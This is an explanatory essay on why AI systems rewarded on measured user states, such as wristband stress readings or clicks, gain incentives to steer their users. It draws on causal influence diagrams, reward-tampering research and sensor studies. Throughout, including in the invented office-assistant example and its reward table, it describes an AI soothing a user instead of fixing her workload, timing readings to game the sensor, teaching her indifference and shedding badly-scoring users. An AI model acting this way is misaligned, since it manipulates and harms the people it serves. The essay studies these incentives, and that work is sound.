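# Incentives to steer the human when AI optimizes measured user states

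## Systems that are scored on how their user feels

Affective computing is the part of computer science that deals with human emotion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) repeats the field's usual definition, which includes computing that "deliberately influences" emotion as well as computing that detects it. Most systems in the field estimate how a person feels from the body, face, voice, words or behaviour, and then use the estimate. A few also learn, by trial and error, what makes the person feel better according to the estimate. Such a system can succeed by improving the person's circumstances, by changing the person, or by changing only the measurement.

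Suppose a company gives one of its accountants a software assistant with access to her calendar, messages and task list. Every few minutes, the assistant estimates her stress from a wristband she wears. The developers want her working life to be less stressful, so they give the assistant points whenever the estimate falls.

Suppose an assistant is scored on keeping an office worker's estimated stress low, and the estimate is high in the last week of the quarter. The assistant can improve its score in several ways. It can show her manager that she is doing the work of two people and get some of it moved to a colleague. It can play quiet music and send reassuring messages until she calms down, even though her workload hasn't changed. It can prompt a two-minute breathing exercise and take the reading immediately afterwards, when her pulse is at its lowest for the day. It can also gradually make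 her care less about her work, by remarking that nobody reads the quarterly figures and praising her on evenings when she leaves things unfinished, until after some months a missed deadline no longer bothers her.

The case is invented, but some published designs are similar. *Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a software engineer who works in a room with smart lighting and climate control and wears a wrist sensor, which detects rising stress during an afternoon of coding. The system decides whether to intervene, wait or leave her alone. It intervenes by adjusting the room's temperature, light and sound, partly because a badly timed breathing reminder would break her concentration. The important difference from the office assistant is that nobody trained this system to lower the stress estimate.

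### What the wristband measures

The review *Biosensing and Biosensors* (2024) uses "biosignal" to mean a bodily response that sensors can detect, such as heart activity, breathing, eye movements, the brain's electrical activity or skin conductance. The accountant's wristband measures her pulse and skin conductance.

The developers care about the user's affect, meaning her feeling or mood. Psychologists often place affect on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, a review of emotion research, puts elation at high arousal and pleasure, and distress or anger at high arousal and displeasure. At low arousal, pleasant affect is calm and unpleasant affect is sadness or lethargy. A person always has a position on these scales, even if it is neutral, as *Conscious experience and emotion* (2026)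 notes. A system that scores affect therefore always has something to score.

Stress combines high arousal with negative valence. In *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables*, Masi, Amprimo and colleagues (2025) describe it as the state that arises when people perceive a gap between the external or internal demands on them and their resources for coping. By that definition, someone can reduce the accountant's stress by lowering the demands on her, strengthening her ability to meet them, or changing what she regards as a demand. A fall in arousal is ambiguous without a measure of valence, because she may have moved from distress to calm or from distress to lethargy. A wrist sensor may give similar readings for an accountant who has relaxed and one who has given up.

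The reading is the output of the sensor or estimator, such as a stress level of 70 out of 100. It can differ from the feeling it is meant to show. Skin conductance, for example, responds to attention and physical effort as well as to stress. *From Raw Signals to Understood States* (Papakostas, Troussas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "signal-to-meaning gap" for the difference between what sensors measure and what a psychologist, or the person herself, would recognise as her state. A measured user state is always a reading rather than the state itself, whether it comes from a wristband or from the wording of a chat message. The assistant is scored on the reading because the reading is all it receives.

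### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The system observes a state, which for the office assistant might be the latest readings, the hour and the length of the task list. It takes an action, receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains in *If We Succeed* (2022) that the algorithm uses many such transitions to update its estimate of how valuable each state or action is, or to directly adjust its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state.

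*PulseRide* (Zahid, Scott and colleagues, 2025) presents a working motorised wheelchair that helps its user push. A policy switches the motors on or leaves them off, and its reward favours moderate exertion. The state consists of the user's heart rate, features of her electrocardiogram, the chair's speed and the previous action. Each user first pushes for 135 seconds at three levels of effort to set her personal heart-rate zones. She then pushes for 20 minutes while the policy learns when help keeps her in the middle zone.

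The reward does not depend on why the user feels better. If the office assistant receives one point after the manager moves some work and one point after a well-timed breathing exercise, training equally strengthens the behavior that led to each. Manipulation can therefore develop in such a system without anyone programming it or even thinking of it.

How far ahead the system looks is its horizon. Engineers usually set it with a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 up to 1. The system then maximises a sum in which each later reward counts for less:

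r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ at 0, only the next reward matters. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts about 0.00003 times as much as an immediate one, and with γ at 0.99 it counts about 0.37 times as much.

The horizon setting matters a good deal for the accountant. The breathing exercise raises the system's score immediately. A talk with the manager may make her tense for an afternoon and raise the score from next week. Teaching her indifference takes the longest to raise the score, but the gain then continues. A developer who lengthens the horizon enough to make the talk with the manager worthwhile also lets the system benefit from slowly changing her attitudes.

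### Information, target or reward

A system can use a measured state in three ways, and they carry different risks.

A system can use its estimate of the user's state as information for choosing an action. Wu and colleagues report that in air traffic management, an estimate of the controller's mental workload from brain activity can trigger automation that takes over some tasks. Affective Agent similarly uses its stress estimate as "auxiliary evidence rather than ground truth" and weighs it against the user's schedule, the state of the room and what has worked before. Its designers trained it to match the decisions that a simulator marked as correct, and did not reward an action merely because the stress estimate fell afterwards. It matched those decisions in 78 or 81 per cent of 1,600 simulated cases, depending on which language model it used, compared with 48 per cent for a set of fixed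 rules. No real person has yet worn the system.

The boundary between using feelings as information and being scored on them is less firm than it may sound. Mun and colleagues' system also stores its last five interventions, with the body's response to each, and uses them in later decisions. This could lead it to favor whatever lowers the reading. Using feelings as information is also not necessarily benign. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) discusses a short film in which a virtual waiter reads each diner's face to sell more food. The waiter is scored on sales rather than on how the diners feel.

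The user can also set the target state herself. A meditation aid that shows its user her own skin conductance, so that she learns to lower it, is meant to change her. There is little to object to in that, because she chose the goal, can watch the number, can judge whether the calm is worth having, and can stop when she likes. If the accountant had downloaded a breathing app for her own use, she would have wanted it to affect her pulse.

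Finally, the state can be the reward itself. Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, designed a robot that plays checkers and receives

reward = (game score + 2 × emotion score) / 3.

The game score is +1 when the human player is losing and −1 when the player is winning, which is supposed to keep the game challenging. The emotion score is +1 for a happy face or −1 for an angry one, multiplied by 1 − e^(−n), where n is the number of peaks in skin conductance. One peak gives a factor of 0.63 and three give 0.95. With no peaks the factor is zero, so a smile alone adds nothing to the score. The robot therefore scores highest when the player is losing, smiling and physiologically aroused. It can try to bring this about by making the game harder or easier, or by showing a happy, angry or neutral face on its screen.

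The robot learned from a log of five people who each played for about 36 minutes while it chose its actions at random. Chu and colleagues then compared how accurately six learning algorithms estimated future reward, which doesn't show how a trained robot would treat a player over many games. The wheelchair trained for only 20 minutes. Experiments this short leave no time for anyone's attitudes to shift, so they provide little evidence that such systems don't change attitudes.

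Hume AI has advertised something similar. Its 2024 product page for a voice interface, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, invited developers to "Optimize for happiness" and stated that the product learned from users' reactions. By mid-2026 the company described its business as data and evaluation for emotionally intelligent voice AI. A slogan is weak evidence of what engineers put into a reward function, but it suggests that optimizing for happiness appeals to customers.

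Steering is the greatest concern when a system is rewarded for the user's state, because the measurement alone then determines which actions training reinforces. When the system uses the state only as information, someone has separately specified what a good action is. When the user chooses the state as her own target, she judges the result.

A single system can combine these uses. In the wheelchair, the goal of moderate exertion is meant to be the user's, and it is also the reward. This seems to work reasonably well. In tests with ten people, Zahid and colleagues found that users stayed in the moderate heart-rate zone up to 71.7 per cent longer than in a manual chair. But heart rate is very nearly the thing the user wants to control, and the policy can do little except run a motor, without even being able to brake. The accountant might also agree that she would like to be less stressed,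 but this is much weaker evidence that she would accept how the assistant pursues that goal, because it can act through her calendar and messages over several months.

### Routes to a higher score

One of the office assistant's options is *changing the situation*, for example by getting its user's workload cut. Her circumstances improve, so she feels better, and the reading improves as a result. This is presumably what the developers intended.

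Soothing the accountant while her work piles up is *changing the person*, since it alters her feelings and not her circumstances. The calm passes, and she may be glad of it. Teaching her not to care about deadlines also changes her, but this change goes deeper, lasts longer and affects her ability to object. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "affective self-alienation" for a gradual process in which a system shapes a person's emotional responses until they lose touch with her own history of valuing things. It argues that because emotions help determine what people notice, she cannot easily tell what she has stopped caring about. The argument is philosophical and doesn't rest on experiments with office workers. If it is right, asking the accountant a year later whether she is content with her new attitude would be a poor check, because she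 would probably say yes.

The breathing exercise is a mixed case. It changes her, briefly and harmlessly, but its timing lets two calm minutes represent a bad day in the score. This is *changing the reading*, because the score improves while her circumstances, and her feelings over most of the day, stay the same. A loose wristband that misses half the signal could have the same effect without any exercise.

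A system with many users can also improve its score by losing the users who score badly. Suppose the company gives the assistant to ten people and judges it on their average stress. Nine have a stress reading of 40 and one has a reading of 90, so the average is 45. If the tenth finds the assistant so irritating that he takes off the wristband or resigns, the average drops to 40, although nobody is calmer. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between a content recommender changing what a given user responds to and changing who its users are. Its example of the latter is a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderate readers. This may look like better performance in the recommender's statistics.

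Krueger and colleagues add that a system's influence on its own data is not bad in itself. A working collision alarm changes its data because drivers who heed it do not crash. Cutting the accountant's workload is also a welcome influence, but the score rises whether or not the influence is welcome.

### Where the question comes from

The question goes back to recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, videos and articles people see. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks learns to change users' preferences, rather than just discover them, so that their clicks become more predictable. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

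The 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quoted the passage, called the claim bold and surprising, and asked what supported it. Later work has mostly tried to make the worry precise. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating its user's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) say that systems trained over long horizons have direct incentives to manipulate users.

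To gain by changing a user, a recommender scored on clicks has to change her preferences so that she clicks more. The office assistant is scored on an estimate of the accountant's inner state, so a change in that state can raise its score even if she does nothing.

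## How a score on the user creates a reason to change the user

Whether a system can gain by changing its user depends on what its actions affect and what determines its reward. Researchers often study this with a causal influence diagram, which shows a system's decisions and rewards, with arrows for what affects what.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams in which squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow from something to a decision means that the system has that information when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so something that changes over time, such as a person's mood, gets a new circle at every step.

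The method combines an older tool from decision analysis with modern causal graphs, and people still use it. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that must run or reject a script, where arrows lead from that decision to how helpful and how safe the outcome is.

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, uses these diagrams to define the instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has this incentive on a variable when it can gain reward by influencing that variable. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, an explanation for a wider audience, describes such variables as those a system is "both able and willing to control". In its example, Mr Jones cares about his grass and would like to control the weather, but he has no instrumental control incentive on the weather because none of his decisions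 affect it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the exact definition. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for some alternative action a,

E[U with X as it would be under a] ≠ E[U].

U is the total reward, and E[U] is its expected value when the system acts optimally on the information it has. On the left, the system still acts optimally, but X takes the value that action a would have given it. Suppose the office assistant's best action is to play music, which brings an expected reward of 60 points. If the music played but the accountant's mood stayed as bad as it would have been in silence, the expected reward would be 40. The two numbers differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her mood. The assistant also determines which playlist title appears on her screen, but if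 the title doesn't affect the reading, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on it.

Checking the definition of an instrumental control incentive requires numbers, but a simpler rule requires only the diagram. A diagram allows such an incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to that variable and on to a reward. An arrow means only that one thing can affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Strictly, the rule applies to a single decision. For a system that acts repeatedly, Farquhar and colleagues hold its later behavior fixed and examine only the present action.

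### The user as a hidden variable

Kasirzadeh and Evans start from a naive diagram of a news recommender. The state is a record of the user's recent clicks. The recommender picks an article based on this record, a new record follows, and the reward comes from comparing the two. In this diagram, a recommendation affects the reward only through the click record, and the user's opinions are not included.

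They then imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined the platform. It has shown both of them the same three articles about student politics, and both clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so something outside the record must affect the next click.

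Kasirzadeh and Evans add this as a hidden variable, θᵀ, which stands for the interests and opinions that the user's recorded behaviour does not capture. It has an arrow to her next click. It also has an arrow coming in from the previous recommendation, because what people read can change what interests them. The two arrows create a new path:

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

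The designers want the recommender to earn reward through clicks on articles that suit the user as she is. But recommendations can also change her opinions, which affect what she clicks. This allows an instrumental control incentive on her opinions, even though they are not part of the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans think no practical redesign of the click record would easily remove the link between opinions and clicks.

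They give two definitions of user tampering. Under Definition 1, tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at some step. To have such a goal, the recommender must be able to change those opinions, and the change must raise its expected reward. If no possible shift in the user's opinions would bring more clicks, tampering is not learnable, even though the diagram contains the path.

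Under Definition 2, a recommender *exploits* tampering if its learned policy recommends something different in at least one state than a comparison policy would. The comparison policy is the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans separate the definitions because a system may never learn to tamper even when it could gain from doing so, though a recommender in their simulation did learn to.

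Definition 2 does not require anyone to guess at a motive from the system's behaviour. It would be hard to apply to a deployed system, since the second world does not exist and two training runs can produce different policies by chance. It also identifies policies that make use of harmless influence on the user, including some that many people would welcome. For example, a music app might play easy piano pieces this month so that a listener will enjoy harder ones next month. If the same training would not produce an app that plays the easy pieces in a world where her taste could not develop, the app meets the definition.

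It also leaves out influence that the policy makes no use of. Suppose a recommender optimizes only for the next click and shows angry posts because people click on them. Its users may become angrier, but it would have shown the same posts if they couldn't, so it does not exploit tampering. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader test. It compares how a person's "cognitive state", which can include emotions as well as preferences and beliefs, develops under the system with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. By this test, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes that development, even as a side effect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly measures how far a person's preferences shift from where they would have been under a baseline policy, and proposes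 limits on the total shift and on the shift in any one step.

Both kinds of comparison are useful. A user will probably care most about what happens to her, which the comparison with inaction or a baseline addresses directly. A developer who wants to know whether the reward itself favors changing users needs something closer to Definition 2.

### Tampering with transitions

Everitt and colleagues had already discussed a similar problem as reward tampering. They mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes. If that is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, they count this influence as tampering with the process that produces the reward.

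One of their two main categories is reward function tampering, in which a system changes the program that turns events into points. In their example, a robot on a grid is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, but the program initially rewards rocks by mistake. The user corrects the program if the robot visits her square, but the robot can also alter the program by stepping on certain other squares. An ordinary RL system that acts optimally will change the program so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, and then collect both.

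Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that when a recommender changes its user's opinions, it changes how she responds to an article, while the reward for a click stays at one point. In reinforcement learning, her response is part of the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. They therefore describe user tampering as "transition tampering".

The distinction matters mainly because some of the available remedies rely on an intended reward function that stays the same whatever the system does. The diamond example has such a function. With "direct learning", the system treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and uses the user's feedback as evidence about it. With a "counterfactual" reward function, the system is trained to maximise the reward function the user would have supplied if the system had followed a safe default policy. A recommender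 has no comparable fixed reward function, because its recommendations can change what the user likes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans add that these remedies depend on an assumption they call "uninformativity", which is that the hidden quantity the designers want to protect has no effect on the next state. This is plausible in the diamond example, since the intended reward function does not affect where the rocks are. It is false in a recommender, because a user's tastes affect what she clicks on and the clicks make up the state. A developer could satisfy the assumption by removing all information about the user's responses from the state, but the recommender could not then learn which recommendations work.

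Another remedy does not need this assumption. The developer could model the user's current preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts, not for her actual clicks. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing her. But Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that anyone knows how to build a sufficiently detailed model or keep it current. If the user becomes interested in politics on her own and the model isn't updated, the recommender will keep showing her little of it. If the developer updates the model from her behaviour, the recommender can again gain by changing her. To avoid both problems, the developer would have to distinguish changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote in 2023 that this needed further research.

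This argument seems right for a recommender that earns a point per click. But it depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does too. If the user rated every article by pressing a button, one could reasonably describe her as the reward function. For the office assistant, the reward is a fixed calculation on a wristband's output, and the accountant's feelings are part of the world that the wristband measures. Changing her feelings is therefore closer to transition tampering, and the remedies have the same difficulty.

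### From clicks to feelings

In an appendix, Kasirzadeh and Evans consider a recommender whose reward depends on observed responses that may not be included in the state, such as dwell time, which is how long a user stays on an article after clicking. They add a second hidden variable, θᴿ, because two users with identical records may respond differently to the same article. In their diagram, an arrow runs from each recommendation to θᴿ at the next step, so the recommender can affect its later reward by changing how the user tends to respond. The diagram keeps the same structure if the reward depends on a biosignal, such as pulse or skin conductance, instead of dwell time.

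The checkers-playing robot of Chu and colleagues comes close to this. Its state records whether the player is winning, losing or drawing, whether her face is happy, angry or neutral, and whether her skin conductance shows arousal. This allows only 18 combinations. One player may be smiling because she enjoys a close game, and another because the robot's last move was absurd. Like Alice and Bob, the two players can have identical records and earn the robot the same reward.

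None of these papers draws a diagram for an assistant that is meant to improve a measured feeling, but their method extends to one easily. For the office assistant, the diagram needs an action, the accountant's situation, her feeling, the reading and the reward. The three routes to a higher score become three kinds of path from the action to the reward:

- **Changing the situation:** action → situation → feeling → reading → reward
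- **Changing the person:** action → feeling → reading → reward
- **Changing the reading:** action → reading → reward

A fuller diagram would include the accountant's attitude to her work on each day, with an arrow from today's attitude to tomorrow's situation, because someone who no longer minds missing deadlines will probably miss more of them.

Everitt and Hutter (2018) drew an earlier, partly similar diagram in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. A human supervisor watches a robot and gives it reward, for instance by pressing a button. The designers intend the robot's action to affect the state of the world, but the diagram also has arrows for its unintended effects on the supervisor, on what the supervisor sees and on the reward signal. Examples include an AI that gives its supervisor a drug that makes people likely to approve of anything, and a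 robot that has a reward button on its head and presses it by banging its head against a wall.

The supervisor's job in that diagram is to judge the robot's work, so a direct effect on the supervisor is easy to classify as a fault. The accountant's feeling is different because the assistant's purpose is to improve it. Even when the assistant cuts her workload, it earns its reward through her feeling. An instrumental control incentive on her feeling is therefore not evidence of a fault. If her feeling replaced the hidden opinions in Definition 1, tampering would be learnable for every assistant that can earn reward by reducing stress.

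The fault must therefore lie in the path the assistant takes to lower stress. Soothing the accountant and reducing her workload may lower her stress equally, but only the second removes the cause. This makes the problem harder than in a recommender, where developers can at least aim to remove any incentive to change the user. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. They propose training systems to have no incentive to control it. Feelings seem delicate too, but an assistant with no incentive to affect stress could not do its job, so the developers would have to block some paths and keep others.

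The direct path to the reading matches Everitt and colleagues' second main category, tampering with the input to the reward function. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that the car has arrived, so the car stops driving. They count a change in what a sensor picks up as tampering only if it goes beyond the intended range, which excludes ordinary variation, as when a robot turns its head. They note that a camera works normally when someone puts a picture in front of it. The wristband likewise works normally when the assistant takes readings just after breathing exercises.

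Everitt and colleagues note that this incentive is somewhat weaker when the system also uses the observation to choose its actions. If the office assistant measures the accountant only after breathing exercises, its measurements no longer show which meetings upset her. This weakens the incentive only if the assistant could have scored higher by using that information.

Everitt and colleagues also give a rule for observations that affect the reward only through the system's own later actions. The system's only reason to influence such an observation is to make it more informative about something else. This supports the view that using a stress estimate as information is safer than using it as the reward. An assistant rewarded for finished work that used the wristband only to decide when to interrupt might ask the accountant to tighten the strap for a more accurate reading, but it would gain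 nothing from an artificially low one. The search for information can still be unpleasant for the user. Everitt and colleagues mention a system that forcefully interrogates its user to learn her preferences.

### Which route earns the most

A causal influence diagram shows which paths exist but not how much reward each one yields. To compare the paths in the office example, we can use invented numbers. Each day the assistant receives a reward of 100 minus the accountant's stress reading. Without help, the reading is 60, so the assistant receives 40 a day for doing nothing.

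If the assistant tries to reduce her workload, nothing improves for three days while the manager reassigns tasks. After that, the reading falls to 30 and the assistant earns 70 a day. Soothing her lowers the reading to 40 at once, which earns 60 a day. Measuring her just after breathing exercises gives a reading of 35, which earns 65 a day. Teaching her indifference earns only 45 a day for five days, but then the reading drops to 20 and the assistant earns 80 a day. This final reading is lower than the one from reducing her workload because even busy weeks no longer bother her.

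| Route | Reward per day | Total over 1 day | Total over 10 days | Total over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the workload | 40 for 3 days, then 70 | 40 | 610 | 2,010 |
| Soothe her | 60 | 60 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Time the reading | 65 | **65** | **650** | 1,950 |
| Teach indifference | 45 for 5 days, then 80 | 45 | 625 | **2,225** |

Timing the reading scores highest over one day or ten days, and teaching indifference scores highest over thirty. Fixing the workload, which is what the developers wanted, does not score highest over any of these periods. Over thirty days it beats soothing and timing but is still 215 points behind teaching indifference.

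Carroll and colleagues say influence has an "opportunity cost", since a system may give up reward while it is changing someone. For the first five days, teaching indifference earns the assistant 20 points a day less than timing the reading, a total loss of 100 points. It then earns 15 points a day more, so it is ahead from day 12. The workload fix earns 25 points a day less than timing for three days and then only 5 a day more, so it does not overtake timing until day 19.

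A discount factor gives a similar result when the assistant continues indefinitely and reward is measured as a discounted daily average. With a γ of 0, timing averages 65 and indifference 45. With a γ of 0.9, timing averages 65 and indifference 65.7. With a γ of 0.99, timing averages 65, the workload fix 69.1 and indifference 78.3.

The result changes if the workload fix works better. Suppose the manager removes enough work to bring the reading down to 15, so that the assistant earns 85 a day after the first three days rather than 70. The fix then has the highest total at every horizon of seven days or more, earning 715 over ten days and 2,415 over thirty. The sensor, the reward formula and the three kinds of path are the same, so the incentive to choose a bad route depends on how much each route yields, how long it takes, and how far ahead the system looks.

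Definition 2 would need to be adapted for systems that are supposed to improve feelings. Applied literally, it would compare the assistant with one trained in a world where its actions could not affect the accountant's feelings. Fixing the workload would earn nothing extra in that world, so even an ideal assistant would appear to exploit tampering. A better comparison world removes only the direct effects of the assistant's actions on her feelings, attitudes and readings, and keeps the effects that come from changing her situation. Only the workload fix beats doing nothing in that world. If training finds the best single route over thirty days, the assistant in the original example teaches indifference in the real world but fixes the workload in the comparison world, so it fails the test. If the fix earns 85 a day, the assistant chooses it in both worlds and passes.

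A real assistant could use more than one route, however. It could ask the manager to move some work, then take carefully timed readings during the three days before anything changes. If the two don't interfere, the readings add 25 points on each of those days, and the thirty-day total rises from 2,415 to 2,490. Making the good route the highest-scoring one removes the reason to choose a bad route instead, but the assistant may still gain by using both.

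## What sensors read and how readings come apart from feelings

For the numbers in the office example, we assumed that the accountant's stress reading falls whenever she feels less stressed. Real sensor readings follow feelings much less closely, so the assistant may get no reward for making her feel better.

### What each sensor picks up

Pulse and skin conductance reflect the activity of the nerves that control the body's automatic functions, including the "fight or flight" response to danger. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) describes how, under threat, the heart beats faster and at more even intervals, the sweat glands open, and blood moves from the extremities to the muscles and vital organs. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and an optical sensor on a finger picks up a smaller pulse wave because less blood arrives with each beat. These changes are signs of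 arousal, but they don't directly show whether the person is enjoying herself.

EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) describes it as fast and cheap but poor at locating activity in the brain. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood oxygen near the brain's surface. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) reports that fNIRS copes better with movement than EEG does, but that its signal lags by 5 to 7 seconds. A system that acts every second may have taken several more actions by then, so it is hard to tell which action the person was reacting to.

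Knowing where the brain is active is not enough to tell what a person is thinking or feeling. Donoso links one region behind the forehead to the value of objects, the value of a chosen action and confidence in a rule, so activity there could reflect any of the three.

Facial expressions can add information about valence, but people partly control their faces and may smile out of politeness. Santaniello and colleagues note that some systems that learn from faces require people to adjust their expressions deliberately. This probably makes the feedback clearer, but it also makes a smile more of a deliberate signal than an involuntary sign of feeling.

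The same problem occurs in text. *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) describes an analysis of 351,734 stories about relationships. The usual score adds up positive and negative sentences, so a story full of both love and fury can score near zero, like an indifferent one. The correlation between a story's complexity and its emotional strength was −0.06 with this score, but 0.19 or 0.22 with scores that kept the strength of each sentence. These correlations are all weak, but the choice of score changed their direction.

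### Strong feelings that the sensors missed

*The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It* (Argasiński, July 2026) measured feelings and bodily signals together in 20 adults aged 20 to 34. The participants sorted victims of a virtual-reality bus crash by the urgency of their injuries while the system staged six upsetting events in random order. Argasiński based the events on interviews in which 104 paramedics and firefighters described 919 stressful incidents.

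Participants rated their valence, arousal and six specific emotions at the start and after each event. Inexpensive sensors recorded skin conductance and heart activity throughout. The table shows each average change divided by how much that change varied between people. A value of 1 is large, and a negative value means a fall.

| Event | Felt valence | Felt arousal | Skin conductance | Heart rate |
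|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive bystander | −1.32 | +0.11 | +0.64 | −0.45 |
| Explosion | −1.34 | +0.21 | +1.23 | −1.33 |
| Panicking victim | −1.11 | +0.28 | +0.76 | −0.39 |
| Bystanders filming on phones | −1.23 | +0.03 | +0.42 | −0.53 |
| Victim's miscarriage | −1.72 | −0.13 | +0.18 | −0.47 |
| Scream | −1.21 | +0.11 | +0.27 | −0.93 |

Every event made people feel much worse, but the emotions differed. The bystander mainly caused anger, the explosion fear, and the miscarriage sadness and guilt. A simple classifier using only a person's emotion ratings identified the right event 35 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance.

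The bodily signals showed much less of this. Skin conductance rose clearly for the explosion and more moderately for the panicking victim and the aggressive bystander. The miscarriage upset people most, but the evidence favoured no change in skin conductance. Within the same person, changes in valence and skin conductance correlated at only 0.13, which Argasiński could not distinguish from zero. Argasiński concludes that the body responded much more to how sudden and striking an event was than to what it meant.

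Heart rate fell after the explosion, although people usually associate fear with a racing heart. Argasiński attributes this to the brief slowing that occurs when something abrupt catches a person's attention. A stress score that counts a slower pulse as calm would therefore have shown less stress when the bomb went off.

The choice of baseline also mattered. When Argasiński compared the events with quiet rest, five of the six seemed to raise skin conductance, but only three did in the fairer comparison with similar activity. If a developer scored the office assistant against the accountant's resting level, the assistant could earn points by keeping her seated.

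The study was small. All of its events were unpleasant, so it doesn't show how well the sensors would distinguish pleasure from distress. People rated their arousal only after each event, when a short spike might have passed. Argasiński ran the classifier on the emotion ratings, not the bodily signals, so a better algorithm might get more information from the sensor data. But these limits don't easily explain the weak response to the miscarriage. The study did not test a system that adapts to these signals.

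A gap between sensor readings and feelings would change which actions the office assistant is rewarded for. The accountant's skin conductance might barely change when she reads an email saying her department will close, yet jump when a door slams. An assistant rewarded for low skin conductance could then get more reward by keeping doors quiet than by helping her keep her job. Argasiński points out that a more precise sensor does not help if it measures the wrong thing. The gap also limits some kinds of steering, since the assistant cannot learn to change a feeling that never affects its reward.

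### A judgement of an action and a general state

Some brain signals more closely reflect a person's judgment of what the system just did. An error-related potential is an electrical response that appears in EEG when a person notices a mistake, including one made by a robot. People produce it involuntarily, so a robot could learn from an observer who never presses a button. A stress reading, by contrast, responds to everything in the user's day, so the accountant's stress may rise because of the assistant, her manager or a sick child.

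The two signals therefore create different incentives. A system rewarded for low stress can gain from anything that calms the user, whether or not it concerns the system's task, so it has a reason to influence large parts of her life. A system rewarded for few error potentials gains only when the observer sees fewer mistakes. It can make fewer mistakes, but it can also hide them, distract her, or lower her expectations until clumsy behaviour no longer surprises her. Lowering her expectations still changes her, though probably more narrowly than teaching her not to care about her job.

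An error signal is also easier to connect with the action that caused it than a general state such as mood. The decoder in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) uses two seconds of EEG around each event. A system that is scored on a general state may receive credit for a good mood it did nothing to produce.

### Brain signals as feedback

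Kim's master's thesis, from December 2025, trained a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, had reported the same experiment in July. The decoder estimates the probability p that a stretch of EEG contains an error potential, and the robot receives

brain reward = 1 − p,

together with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. The EEG came from 12 people who had earlier watched a real robot make mistakes. The decoder was right about 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most of them.

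By the last third of training, the robot arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. An arm that received only the task rewards and penalties almost never succeeded, while one with a hand-designed reward for following a good path succeeded in 54 per cent. Results varied widely between runs. The experiment suggests that a fairly unreliable brain signal can still be useful for training a robot.

However, Kim trained the simulated arm without a live observer, replaying the old recordings as if they were feedback on the arm. The arm could not distract an observer or lower her expectations, so the experiment could not have revealed either behaviour. Kim also found that giving the brain signal more weight, up to 0.7, produced the best results. With a live observer, a heavier weight would also increase the reward for influencing her.

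Santaniello and colleagues tested whether brain signals measured with fNIRS can show how well a system is performing. They recruited 25 people to watch or control a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird, and left two out of the analysis. A classifier then predicted the level of performance from the brain signals. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.67 with two levels of performance and 0.46 with three, compared with 0.50 and 0.33 by chance.

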